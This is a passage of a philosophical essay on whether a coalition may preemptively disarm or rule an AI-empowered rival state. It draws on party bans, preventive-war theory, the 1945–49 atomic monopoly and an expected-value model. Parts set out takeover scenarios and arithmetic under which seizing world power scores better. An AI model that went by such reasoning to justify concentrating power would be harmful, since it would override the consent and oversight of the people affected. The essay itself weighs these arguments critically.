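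Lawyers disagree about whether an application to ban the AfD would succeed. The Society for Civil Rights, a legal campaign group, published an expert report in 2026 that rated the chances as good, and more than 1,000 lawyers then called for proceedings. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, advised against them because he thought it would be hard at present to prove that the legal conditions were met. Among voters, 47 per cent opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one in a May 2026 poll reported in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*.

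Saxony-Anhalt's parliament was due to vote on 8 December 2026 on whether to make the AfD's Ulrich Siegmund state premier. taz's *Eine AfD-Regierung?* pointed out that his election would also give the party control of the state's police and intelligence service. The federal and state interior ministers met in Hamburg the week before the vote but agreed on no further steps towards a ban, according to Knauth's *Hamburg: IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026). Several of the conservative ministers wanted to wait for the Cologne court, which planned to open its main hearing in March 2027.

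The weekly Bayerische Staatszeitung described two smaller precautions that the authorities had already taken, neither of which takes away anyone's vote. The interior ministers had dropped their rule that every decision must be unanimous, so that no single state could block the rest. Federal lawmakers had approved a draft law that would let the authorities limit intelligence cooperation with a state if it seriously threatened vital security interests.

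The capacity condition makes it hard to time a ban. A small party isn't dangerous enough to ban. A large one may be, but banning it would deprive millions of voters of their chosen party, and by then it may be running the police in part of the country. A ban would be justified and have fairly few drawbacks during some period between the two, but nobody can tell in advance when that period begins or ends. People who want cautious actors to take power first have the same difficulty. The Communist ban of 1956 is poor evidence for acting against the weak, though they might conclude that the judges were right to do so. The party was already shrinking, and when communists founded a new one in 1968, the authorities let it operate.

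### Applying the conditions to the coalition

Popper, Rawls, Kirshner and the German judges disagree about a good deal, but their work can be combined into five conditions for acting against an opponent. There should be evidence of what the opponent does, not only of what it believes. The opponent should have a real chance of success. Somebody other than the accuser, normally a court, should judge the evidence. The response should be no harsher than the danger requires, and it should come from an existing order with authority over both sides. Not all of them state every condition. Popper's note does not mention courts, for example, and the German court does not test proportionality separately.

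The coalition's strongest evidence is about its rival's capacity, since the rival will be unstoppable in two years if the intelligence reports are right. The evidence about the rival's conduct is weaker, because its leaders have not yet done anything to other countries just by being certain of their values. If they replace their police with machines, they wrong their own citizens, and that may be reason enough to help those citizens. To show a threat to everyone else, the coalition would need signs of a plan to impose those values abroad, such as preparations to disable other states' defences. The coalition's evidence also comes from its own intelligence services, and no judge could stop it from acting if they had tainted that evidence, as German judges could in 2003 when the state's own informants had tainted a case.

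The plan most clearly fails the test of least force, because the coalition would not only disarm its rival but also supervise every other country. Popper's reasoning gives a tolerant society a claim only against the intolerant. When the German court dissolved the Socialist Reich Party, it did not put the Christian Democrats under surveillance in case they later turned fascist. If protection requires supervising every country because any of them might become the next rival, the coalition needs a separate justification for ruling people who have done nothing wrong, which neither Popper nor Rawls provides.

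The coalition would also be creating a new order while claiming to defend an existing one. The German court protects a constitution that binds the judges, the applicants and the accused party, but the world has no equivalent. The International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto action against itself.

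Supporters of acting first can answer that the lack of a court counts in their favour. Citizens must leave some decisions to judges because there are judges to make them, but a threatened state with no court to turn to has to decide for itself or go undefended. They can also argue that the loss could be permanent. A country that fails to stop a dangerous party may suffer terribly and still recover, as Germany did. If AI let the rival's leaders rule indefinitely, there would be no recovery, so it would be reasonable to act earlier and on weaker evidence than Rawls or the German judges would accept.

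I think the second point is the stronger one, but it also applies to the coalition's mistakes.

A mistaken party ban does limited harm, because a later court or parliament can reverse it or let a successor party form. A mistaken takeover by a coalition with a decisive strategic advantage might be as permanent as the takeover it aimed to prevent. The lack of a court also gives the coalition no special right to judge for itself, because its rival and every other state could claim the same right.

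### The coalition under its own rule

Suppose the coalition disables the rival's computers and announces new rules without first showing its evidence to any other government or proposing inspections. To a neutral country, the coalition has given up argument and turned to force, which is how Popper described the intolerant. It is also the more urgent danger, because it already has the power to dominate others and has just used it, while the rival was still two years away from having that power. By the coalition's own standards, other countries have a stronger case for suppressing the coalition than it had for suppressing its rival.

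Rawls's remark about complaints also applies here. The coalition acted on the principle that nobody may impose an order on the world without its consent, so it can hardly complain when others resist the order it has imposed. The coalition's loss of standing to complain would not by itself entitle others to use force. They would need a reasonable belief that their own security was in danger, and a foreign power that can disarm any country gives them good grounds for that belief.

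The coalition could object that if force against the intolerant makes its user intolerant, then a court that bans a neo-Nazi party is intolerant too, and anyone may suppress the court. But the court has an authority that the coalition lacks. The coalition would also act earlier than Popper's defenders, who use force after their opponents have refused to argue and taken up weapons. A preemptor therefore cannot say that the other side refused first. Rawls leaves more room for preemption, since he lets people act on a reasonable belief about danger. But he has in mind citizens under a shared constitution, who can hold their government to account if the belief turns out to be false.

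The coalition might also argue that it wants to keep questions open while the rival wants to close them. That difference is real and would matter a great deal to anyone who could verify it. German judges consider a party's aims too, but in the NPD case they had decades of programmes, speeches and election results as evidence, and they heard both sides. Other countries would have little besides the coalition's word, and the rival could just as easily claim the same aim.

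A more patient coalition could avoid most of this objection. It could publish its evidence and offer to accept every inspection it demanded of others. It would use force only if the rival refused to talk and kept preparing to dominate its neighbours, and then only against those preparations. That would satisfy Popper's conditions about as well as anyone can without a world court. But it would take time, which the rival could use to speed up or hide its work. And even if the coalition stopped the threat, it would not gain any right to govern countries that had threatened nobody.

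## When may one strike first at a danger that has not yet arrived?

A preemptive attack targets an enemy who is about to attack, while a preventive attack targets one who might become dangerous later. Lawyers and philosophers accept preemption far more readily than prevention. In the hypothetical case, the rival is two years away from being unstoppable and has not yet threatened another country. If the coalition disarmed it now, that would be prevention, even if it were called "protective preemption."

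### Imminent and distant attacks

In December 1837, militia from British-ruled Upper Canada crossed the Niagara River and seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. They set it adrift above the Falls. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It would also have to show that the militia had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. The legal scholar Craig Forcese, in *The Law of the Day*, reads this as requiring necessity, proportionality and imminence.

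Webster's words mattered little at first, because states could lawfully go to war for almost any reason. Forcese recounts in *Banning War* that Webster's words became the leading example of lawful self-defence only after states began to outlaw war in the twentieth century.

The coalition clearly fails Webster's test, since two years leave plenty of time for deliberation, but the test may ask too much. In his war memoirs, Winston Churchill mocked the idea that decent people must never strike "till after they have been struck dead" (quoted in International Churchill Society 2013). The political theorist Michael Walzer also found the test too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he would let a state strike first at a "sufficient threat", meaning that the enemy has shown an intent to injure and is preparing actively enough to make that intent a real danger, and that waiting would greatly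 increase the risk. His main example is June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt after Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships and massed troops in Sinai. Walzer suspected that Egypt's president would have been happy to keep up the pressure without a war, but still judged Israel's fear reasonable. He did not extend this permission to wars fought only to stop a neighbour from growing too strong.

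On Walzer's test, the coalition's case depends on the rival's intent. The rival is preparing, and waiting increases the risk, but being certain of its values is not the same as intending to injure other countries.

In 2002, the administration of George W. Bush claimed a right to "preempt" threats that were still forming. Record (2004), a former Senate committee staff member, argued that its war on terrorism was really an effort to keep weapons of mass destruction from hostile states and groups. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely on this reasoning but found no such weapons. Some defenders of first strikes think the traditional distinction between preemptive and preventive war was never very clear. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study submitted to the US Defense Department, argues that much of the distinction expresses a moral preference for peace and adds little to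 analysis.

This is partly right. Imminence matters because, when an attack is about to happen, the evidence is usually good and the alternatives are usually gone. If an attack two years away were just as certain, and only force could stop it, its date would be a weak reason not to strike first. But the coalition's forecast isn't that certain, and the coalition has two years to try other things.

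### Why prevention tempts even rational states

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the basic reason for striking first. Where no authority keeps the peace, he wrote, the most reasonable way to be safe is "anticipation", mastering as many people as possible until nobody is strong enough to be a danger. He recognized that many people would be content with what they have, but he argued that because some enjoy conquest, those who only defend themselves will not survive for long. This is close to the selection argument that Bostrom and MacAskill made more than three centuries later.

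Hobbes's argument doesn't explain why the two sides don't make a deal, since fighting harms both. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), compares preemption to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can trust the other's promise of peace, and repeated dealings don't help, because whoever trusts wrongly may be killed before the next one. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when Europe's leaders had extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not think that one side would attack no matter how they settled their disputes.

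He thinks prevention is more common, and explains it with a different *commitment problem*. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms today, but once it is stronger it will have reason to demand better terms for itself, and nobody can hold it to its promise.

This can make war look better than a bargain. Suppose the coalition and its rival are dividing something worth 100 a year. A war would settle the division permanently but destroy a fifth of the total, leaving the winner with 80 a year. The rival's chance of winning is 30 per cent this year and 70 per cent from next year onwards.

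- If the coalition fights now, it can expect 70 per cent of 80, which is 56 a year.
- If it waits, the rival will be able to expect 56 a year from fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves the coalition 44 a year.

Even if the rival gave the coalition the whole 100 this year as compensation, the coalition would get only 276 over five years by waiting, against 280 by fighting, and the gap would grow every year after that. Both sides would prefer a permanent split, with 65 a year for the coalition and 35 for the rival, to a war today, from which the coalition can expect 56 a year and the rival only 24. But next year the rival would have no reason to keep accepting 35.

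The example uses political scientist Robert Powell's model from *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). If Δ is the increase in the rival's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the total that war destroys, a sufficiently patient state will fight now whenever Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. In the example, Δ(1 − *d*) is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, which is greater than *d* at 0.2. If the rival's chance rose only to 50 per cent, Δ(1 − *d*) would be 0.16 and the coalition would do better to wait. An agreement that limits how strong the rival becomes could therefore remove the motive for war. Fearon points out that a rising state may even want to limit its own strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers used to let one another take compensating territory for this reason. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the commitment problem to a state that is about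 to build superintelligence, where Δ could be very large.

In these models the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked later. The states also understand each other's motives perfectly, and neither is especially greedy. So the temptation to wage preventive war is no evidence that the target has done or will do anything wrong. The coalition would be tempted to attack any country about to overtake it, including one as unsure about values as the coalition itself.

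Fearon doesn't think the preventive motive alone produced war in 1914. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans later, but the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### Killing people who have done nothing yet

A person who attacks somebody without justification becomes *liable* to defensive force, meaning that the victim can use such force, within limits, without wronging the attacker. In "Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent" (2006), the philosopher Jeff McMahan asks how anybody could be liable for a war that has not begun. Leaders who are planning aggression may already be liable, but it is much harder to say this of conscripts in their barracks, who may know nothing of the plan and might refuse to carry it out. McMahan leaves open that prevention is sometimes permissible,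 because killing people who aren't liable could be the lesser evil if it averted something far worse. But that justification is harder to establish than self-defence. Soldiers who have done nothing wrong are also entitled to fight back when attacked, so a preventive attack gives them a just cause.

In "Preventive War" (2004), David Luban objects to the rule that would permit attacks on distant threats more than to the harm done to the victims. If one state could use the rule, every state could. Two hostile neighbours would each have grounds to attack the other, and each would know that the other did. Luban would make an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence, and a growing capacity to do harm. The coalition's rival has the growing capacity, but the coalition has not shown that the rival has a record of violence,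 and it has offered little evidence of militarism or a violent ideology.

The strategist Colin Gray responds to this objection by arguing that states hardly need a foreign example before they use force to protect themselves. He also argues that people who ask for more time for diplomacy often want to delay military action indefinitely. He is probably right that a state bent on attack will not wait for a precedent. But Luban also worries about states that would rather not attack, yet might if they knew their neighbours accepted the doctrine.

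In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a system meant to allow preventive force while controlling its abuse. A state wanting to act would first present its evidence to the UN Security Council, and an impartial body would check the state's claims afterwards. If the danger proved not to have been real, the attacker would owe compensation, and if the Council had blocked a justified action, the members who blocked it would have to answer for that. A state that failed to win the Council's approval could take its case to a coalition of democracies, under the same system of accountability.

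This would improve on letting each state judge alone, and the hypothetical coalition could adopt much of it. But the proposal relies on penalties after the event, and nobody could make the coalition pay compensation once it had a decisive strategic advantage. It might pay anyway, but only out of goodwill, which outsiders can't verify. Accountable prevention is therefore most plausible for limited strikes, after which the attacker is still weak enough for others to punish.

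### Taking power without bloodshed

Suppose the coalition finds a way to disable the rival's AI chips overnight, and then everyone else's, without killing anyone. McMahan's objection would be much weaker, but several billion people would live under an authority they had not chosen. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit hold that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as a slave is unfree under a kind master. On this view, the coalition would wrong everyone else as soon as it gained this power, however gently it ruled afterwards.

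The lack of consent is a weaker objection than it looks, because hardly anybody has consented to the state they live in. Hobbes counted submission to a conqueror as consent, but few philosophers would do so now. Christopher Heath Wellman offered a better argument in "Liberalism, Samaritanism, and Political Legitimacy" (1996). He argues that states may coerce people without their consent because this is the only way to rescue everyone from the dangers of life without a state, and the burden on each person is reasonable. The coalition could say that it was rescuing everyone from permanent rule by a fanatic.

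That is a serious argument, but it justifies only as much power as the rescue needs. Somebody caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive, but may not keep it afterward. If inspections would stop the rival, Wellman's reasoning gives the coalition no authority to do more. If disabling the rival's machines is enough, that reasoning gives the coalition no authority over anyone else's machines.

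Turning this permission into a duty is harder still. A doctor has no duty to perform a life-saving operation on a competent adult who refuses it. But officials may have a duty to quarantine an infected person who refuses, because that person may endanger others. By analogy, the coalition might have a duty to restrain a rival that really was about to dominate its neighbours. Good results alone would not give it a duty to rule neighbours who endanger nobody. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, would reject that limit. For them, the lack of consent matters only through its effects, such as resentment and resistance, and whether the coalition has a duty to act depends on how reliable the forecast is.

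When a seizure of power is bloodless, it is more often because one side threatens and the other gives in. Such a threat works only if the side making it seems willing to kill if the other refuses.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical parallel to protective preemption comes from the four years when only the United States had atomic bombs. It expected the Soviet Union to build its own, and some people concluded that the United States should use its monopoly to force the world to accept common rules while it still could.

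The best-known of them was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his opposition to the First World War. In August 1945 he hoped, in *The Bomb and Civilization* (Russell, 1945), that some power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to establish "a peaceful hegemony over the rest of the globe". That October he proposed a confederation, led by the United States, with a monopoly of the most powerful weapons. If the Soviet Union was given time to reflect and still refused to join, he thought a war against it would be justified, provided that the victors could win without exhausting themselves, that the new government was democratic, and that its purpose was to make wars less likely.

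Scholars still argue about whether this amounts to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for war from threatening it in the belief that the other side will probably give in. He finds that Russell publicly held the second, milder view from 1945 to 1947. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, likewise describes a conditional threat meant to prevent war. But Russell lost confidence that the threat would work. In May 1948, he wrote in a private letter that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He still recommended the threat, but now expected that somebody would have to carry it out. He told the BBC in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

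Russell's aims grew too, from controlling weapons to also changing what people believed. Perkins notes that Russell's original plan would have taken away only a state's right to arm itself and make war, leaving the Soviet Union free to stay socialist. By November 1948, Russell was saying that the Western alliance must "impose itself upon the whole world" until education had brought everyone to a "unified sanity", and he thought re-educating Russia might take thirty years.

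Albert Einstein wanted world government as much as Russell did, but he made no threat of war. He proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, building the organization without it in the hope that it would join later.

The American government first tried to negotiate control of atomic weapons. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, its representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect every country. No state would be able to veto punishments for violations. The United States would give up its bombs, but only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviets might stop their programme and then see the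 deal fail, leaving the Americans with their bombs and their knowledge. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would destroy their bombs and have to trust a closed society not to build any in secret. Baruch's plan was more than a disguised takeover, because it would eventually have bound the United States too, but it required the Soviets to accept American dominance during the transition, and they refused.

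*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that preventive war had supporters inside the American government. Admiral Ralph Ofstie strongly advocated it in a classified memo. In 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States be ready to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. General Orvil Anderson had already argued that a country commits an overt act of war against another simply by building a force meant to destroy it eventually. If that were true, almost any preventive war would count as self-defence. Anderson and Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly supported preventive war in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. The Air Force removed Anderson from his post at the Air War College. President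 Truman later wrote that war prevents nothing except peace, and preventive war never became official policy.

The monopoly was also weaker than it looked. According to official figures released much later, the United States had 9 atomic bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947. The Harmon Report, a 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs, examined an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. According to Gentile, it concluded that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the Soviet people and strengthen their will to fight. The historian David Holloway notes that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union, and the Joint Chiefs approved a war plan that assumed it would not. So the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage in the full sense. The planners expected a long war in which Soviet armies overran much of Western Europe, rather than the short one Russell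 had imagined.

*NSC 68* (April 1950), a secret National Security Council review of American strategy, compared continuing existing policies, withdrawing into isolation, going to war and rapidly building up the strength of the non-communist world. It recommended the build-up. It argued that the United States could probably strike a powerful blow, but that this force could not by itself improve the American position in the Cold War. A surprise attack would also repel many Americans, and military victory would not settle the underlying conflict between the two systems. The review still left room for preemption, saying the country should be ready to strike, if possible, before a Soviet blow had landed.

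American officials continued to consider preventive war after 1950. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that they took the idea much more seriously between 1949 and 1954 than most scholars had believed. Officials could see that the American lead would not last, and the build-up gave them forces that could do far more damage than those of 1948. In 1953, President Eisenhower asked in a memorandum whether the country's "duty to future generations" might require it to start a war at the best moment. This is very close to the argument for protective preemption. By the end of 1954, his administration had formally rejected preventive war.

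Restraint had serious consequences. *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of Paul Nitze, says that Truman approved the document of that name, which Nitze had taken the lead in drafting, only after the Korean War had begun. His decision would triple the defence budget for the next fiscal year. Nuclear arsenals peaked in the mid-1980s at around 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe until 1989, and more countries acquired the bomb. In 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to the kind of war that Russell had wanted to prevent.

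But restraint also avoided a war that would have begun with the destruction of Soviet cities. The Harmon Report estimated that the bombing would kill up to 2.7 million people, not counting deaths from ground fighting in Europe or the occupation of a defeated Soviet Union. Russell thought the alternatives were a small war soon, a terrible war later, or submission. Perkins points out that Russell had underestimated a fourth, peaceful coexistence. Stalin died in 1953, his successors loosened some of his controls, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a war between the superpowers.

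This does not prove that restraint is safe, because the world may simply have been lucky. If the Cuban crisis had ended in nuclear war, survivors might cite the same four years as proof that Russell was right. The historian Francis Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, describes how policymakers look to nuclear history for direct lessons, while good historians insist on uncertainty and on the particulars of each case. In this case, the United States held back from attacking but not from gaining power, so its success is little evidence of how an actor that holds back from both would fare. It also faced a regime whose rulers grew old and whose officials could lose faith in it. A regime that had handed its police and army to AI might not have these weaknesses.

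### Bombing nuclear programmes

Governments have tried prevention on a smaller scale by bombing nuclear facilities. The political scientist Jack Levy explains that these facilities are common targets because even a small shift in power can provoke an attack if it takes a country across an important military threshold. Acquiring nuclear weapons is the clearest example. Levy cites Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007.

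Both strikes destroyed their targets. Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor, but Saddam Hussein responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium, which ended only after his defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and years of international inspection. In "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer drew on Iraqi sources to conclude that the Iraqi reactor had been poorly suited to making weapons and that the strike pushed Iraq into a more determined effort to get them. Nobody can be sure what Iraq would have done without the strike, but it probably made the danger harder to detect.

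Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists in June 2025, and the United States also bombed three of the main sites. In an early assessment, American intelligence analysts estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Before the attack, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale, in February 2026.

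The strikes in Iraq and Iran damaged equipment and delayed work, but they did not remove the knowledge or motive needed to start again. Without inspectors, an attacker that wants to make the delay permanent has to keep watching the country and be ready to bomb it again.

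## When would taking power first have the better expected outcome?

Consequentialists will want to know how the coalition's two options compare on average. A small model shows what the comparison depends on. Its figures are invented for illustration, and it holds the rival's behaviour fixed, so an attempt to take power doesn't make the rival hurry or strike back.

### A break-even model

Give an open future the value 1 and a catastrophe, such as a war that ends civilization, the value 0. The comparison needs six more numbers:

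- *r* is the chance that the rival takes over if the coalition holds back.
- *v* is the value of the future under the rival.
- *c* is the chance that the coalition's attempt to seize power causes a catastrophe.
- *s* is the chance that the attempt succeeds if it causes no catastrophe.
- *h* is the chance that the coalition, having won, later reopens the future.
- *w* is the value of the coalition's rule if it never does.

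Holding back is worth (1 − *r*) + *rv*. Seizing power is worth (1 − *c*)[*s*(*h* + (1 − *h*)*w*) + (1 − *s*)*v*], where (1 − *s*)*v* covers a failed attempt that leaves the rival in charge.

Suppose *v* and *c* are both 0.1, *s* is 0.7 and *w* is 0.4. If *h* is 0.3, a victory for the coalition is worth 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.4), or 0.58. The chance of failure lowers the value of seizing power to 0.436, and the risk of catastrophe lowers it further to about 0.39. Holding back is worth 1 − 0.9*r*, so seizing power does better only if *r* is above about 0.68. If *h* is 0.8, seizing power is worth about 0.58 and does better if *r* is above about 0.47.

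| Change to the case with *h* = 0.3 | Value of seizing | Seizing wins if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| *h* rises to 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| *w* rises to 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| *s* rises to 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| *c* falls to 0 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| *v* falls to 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

A change in *r* matters more than an equal change in any of the other inputs. Raising *r* by ten percentage points lowers the value of holding back by 0.09, while a ten-point change in *c*, *s*, *h* or *w* changes the value of seizing power by only about 0.04. But *h* is very hard to estimate, and raising it from 0 to 1 lowers the break-even point from 0.80 to 0.38. Even if a coalition were certain to give power back, seizing it would have the better expected outcome only if the rival had more than a 38% chance of otherwise winning. How bad the rival is makes surprisingly little difference. If its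 rule were as bad as a catastrophe, the break-even point would fall only to 0.63, because a failed attempt would then end in that worse outcome too.

Seizing power can still have a much better expected outcome. Suppose the coalition has the rival's signed orders for a takeover, so *r* is 0.9. It also has a tested way to disable the rival's machines, so *s* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.05, and its commanders answer to several parliaments that want the power returned, so *h* is 0.8. With *v* and *w* unchanged, seizing is worth about 0.76 and holding back 0.19. At that level of *r*, even a coalition with the original odds that never intended to step down would do better by seizing, which would be worth 0.28 against 0.19 for holding back. So people who think a value-confident actor is almost certain to win have the arithmetic right when they favour acting first.

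The model counts every failed attempt as a victory for the rival, which is a pessimistic assumption for the coalition. If failure instead put the coalition back where it started, the break-even point would be about 0.55 with *h* at 0.3, and 0.27 with *h* at 0.8. That assumption is too optimistic, though, because few rivals would carry on as before after surviving an attempt to disarm them.

### How far can the coalition trust its figures?

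Governments have misjudged *r* badly. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two cases in which able and well-meaning people believed they were in a race with a totalitarian enemy that was barely competing. Nazi Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a full atomic bomb project. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. That year, American intelligence revised its estimate of the Soviet total to four, when the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND Corporation analyst who had worked to close this "missile gap", later wrote that the new figure virtually demolished the premise that the Soviets were seeking world conquest as Hitler had.

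The essay picks its cases to make a point, and it admits that intelligence also underestimates rivals. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it needed four years. A wrong estimate can also be reasonable. In 1941 nobody in Britain or America could rule out a German bomb. But a mistake about *r* can lead to a much worse choice. If the coalition believes *r* is 0.75 when it is actually 0.25, it gives up a future worth about 0.78 for an attempt worth 0.39.

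Small errors also add up when they are all in the same direction. If the coalition puts *s* at 0.8 when it is really 0.7, *c* at 0.05 when it is really 0.1, and *h* and *w* at 0.5 each when they are really 0.3 and 0.4, it will think it needs an *r* of only 0.46. None of those errors looks extreme by itself, and people who have spent years preparing a plan are likely to make all of them.

### The most optimistic group decides

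The trouble gets worse when several groups could act. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want the common good and who must each decide whether to take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value with some error. If any one of them can go ahead alone, the one with the highest estimate effectively decides, and that estimate is probably too high even if no agent is biased.

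Let *p* be the chance that one group wrongly judges a harmful action worthwhile. If *N* groups judge independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose seizing power would make things worse, but each of five groups able to do it has a 10 per cent chance of believing otherwise. The chance that at least one tries is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. With ten groups it is about 65 per cent.

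Bostrom and his co-authors ask agents in this position to act alone less often, by enough to cancel the bias, and suggest several ways to do so. The agents can pool their evidence and reasoning, although this is awkward when the plan is secret, and people who have shared everything may still disagree. Or each agent can correct its own estimate by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it a mistake. In one of their examples, the typical error is as large as the typical difference in value between initiatives. An agent deciding alone should then act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error, and with four, only if it is above the full typical error.

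The third remedy, "comply in action, defy in thought", changes an agent's conduct but not its beliefs. An agent can defer to existing law, promote a majority vote and abide by it, or, if nobody can communicate, act only if it thinks a majority would approve. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, since the decision would rest on one ordinary judgement instead of the most hopeful one. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to act can vote, the vote leaves out anyone who thought the action wrong and so never built the means to do it. A vote on seizing world power would have this defect if only the states that had prepared to seize it took part. It would also leave out the billions of people who would live under the result, who have their own claim to a say.

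The 41 per cent figure depends on assumptions that only partly fit the coalition. Groups that rely on the same intelligence tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors coincided completely, the chance would stay at 10 per cent and a vote among them wouldn't help. The basic model also assumes that the action is equally good whoever takes it, but anyone who seizes power thinks it matters a great deal who does. That probably makes things worse, because each group could also be wrong about whether it is the right one to act.

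The bias also reverses when any member of a group can block a joint action. If each of the coalition's twelve governments has a veto and an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing a needed measure, the coalition will fail to act 72 per cent of the time. So the curse is a reason to make group decisions well, but not always a reason for inaction.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects more generally that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Ellsberg later leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of American policy in Vietnam, which most colleagues with access to them presumably thought should stay secret. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that dissidents have often done good. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have suppressed independent action so heavily that the curse helped correct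 for this. A better reply in the coalition's case is that newspapers, courts and voters remained free to decide what to do about Ellsberg's leak, whereas a successful seizure of power removes that freedom.

### What waiting can teach

In the model so far, the coalition chooses once, using what it knows today. If it can learn more by waiting, the calculation changes. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this problem for wilderness that a developer might destroy for good. Suppose that developing a valley is worth 10 now and 9 next year. Left wild, the valley is worth either 16 or nothing, with equal chances, so 8 on average, and a simple comparison favours developing now. But if people will know next year which it is, they can wait, then keep the valley if it is worth 16 and develop it for 9 if it is worth nothing. That plan is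 worth 12.5 on average. Without the new knowledge, waiting would be worth only 9, because the best choice next year would be to develop. The difference of 3.5 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Suppose *r* is 0.7 in the coalition's case and *h* is 0.3. Seizing power today has an expected value of 0.39, slightly better than the 0.37 from never seizing it. But suppose six more months of intelligence would settle whether the rival will take over, while the delay would cut the chance of a successful seizure from 0.7 to 0.5. If the coalition waits and seizes power only if the intelligence predicts a takeover, the expected value rises to about 0.51, or about 0.44 if the intelligence is right only 80 per cent of the time. If instead nobody could stop the rival after six months, seizing power today would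 be better, because the coalition couldn't act on what it learned and the expected value of waiting would fall back to 0.37.

Option value therefore counts against whichever step is harder to undo, and sometimes neither step can be undone. *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, an article on environmental law and risk regulation, qualifies its own precautionary principle by noting that irreversible harms are sometimes on all sides of a problem. In climate policy, for example, emissions can do permanent damage, but money spent on the wrong power stations is also hard to recover. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook, waiting can be best when knowledge improves quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may arrive soon. The coalition's choice similarly depends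 on how fast its spies learn compared with how fast its rival builds.

The coalition can learn about *r* by waiting, but it would learn most about *h* and *w* by ruling, when the knowledge might come too late to use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes these two ways of learning, by waiting and by doing. In its model, a firm that restrains itself today can still halt tomorrow if bad news arrives, but it gives up gains in the meantime. A firm that pushes ahead learns from experience but may be unable to go back.

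### Do enormous stakes settle the matter?

Some people would object that this caution overlooks how much is at stake. If the future could contain ten thousand trillion lives, raising its chances by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than everyone now living. The deaths that seizing power might cause would look small in comparison.

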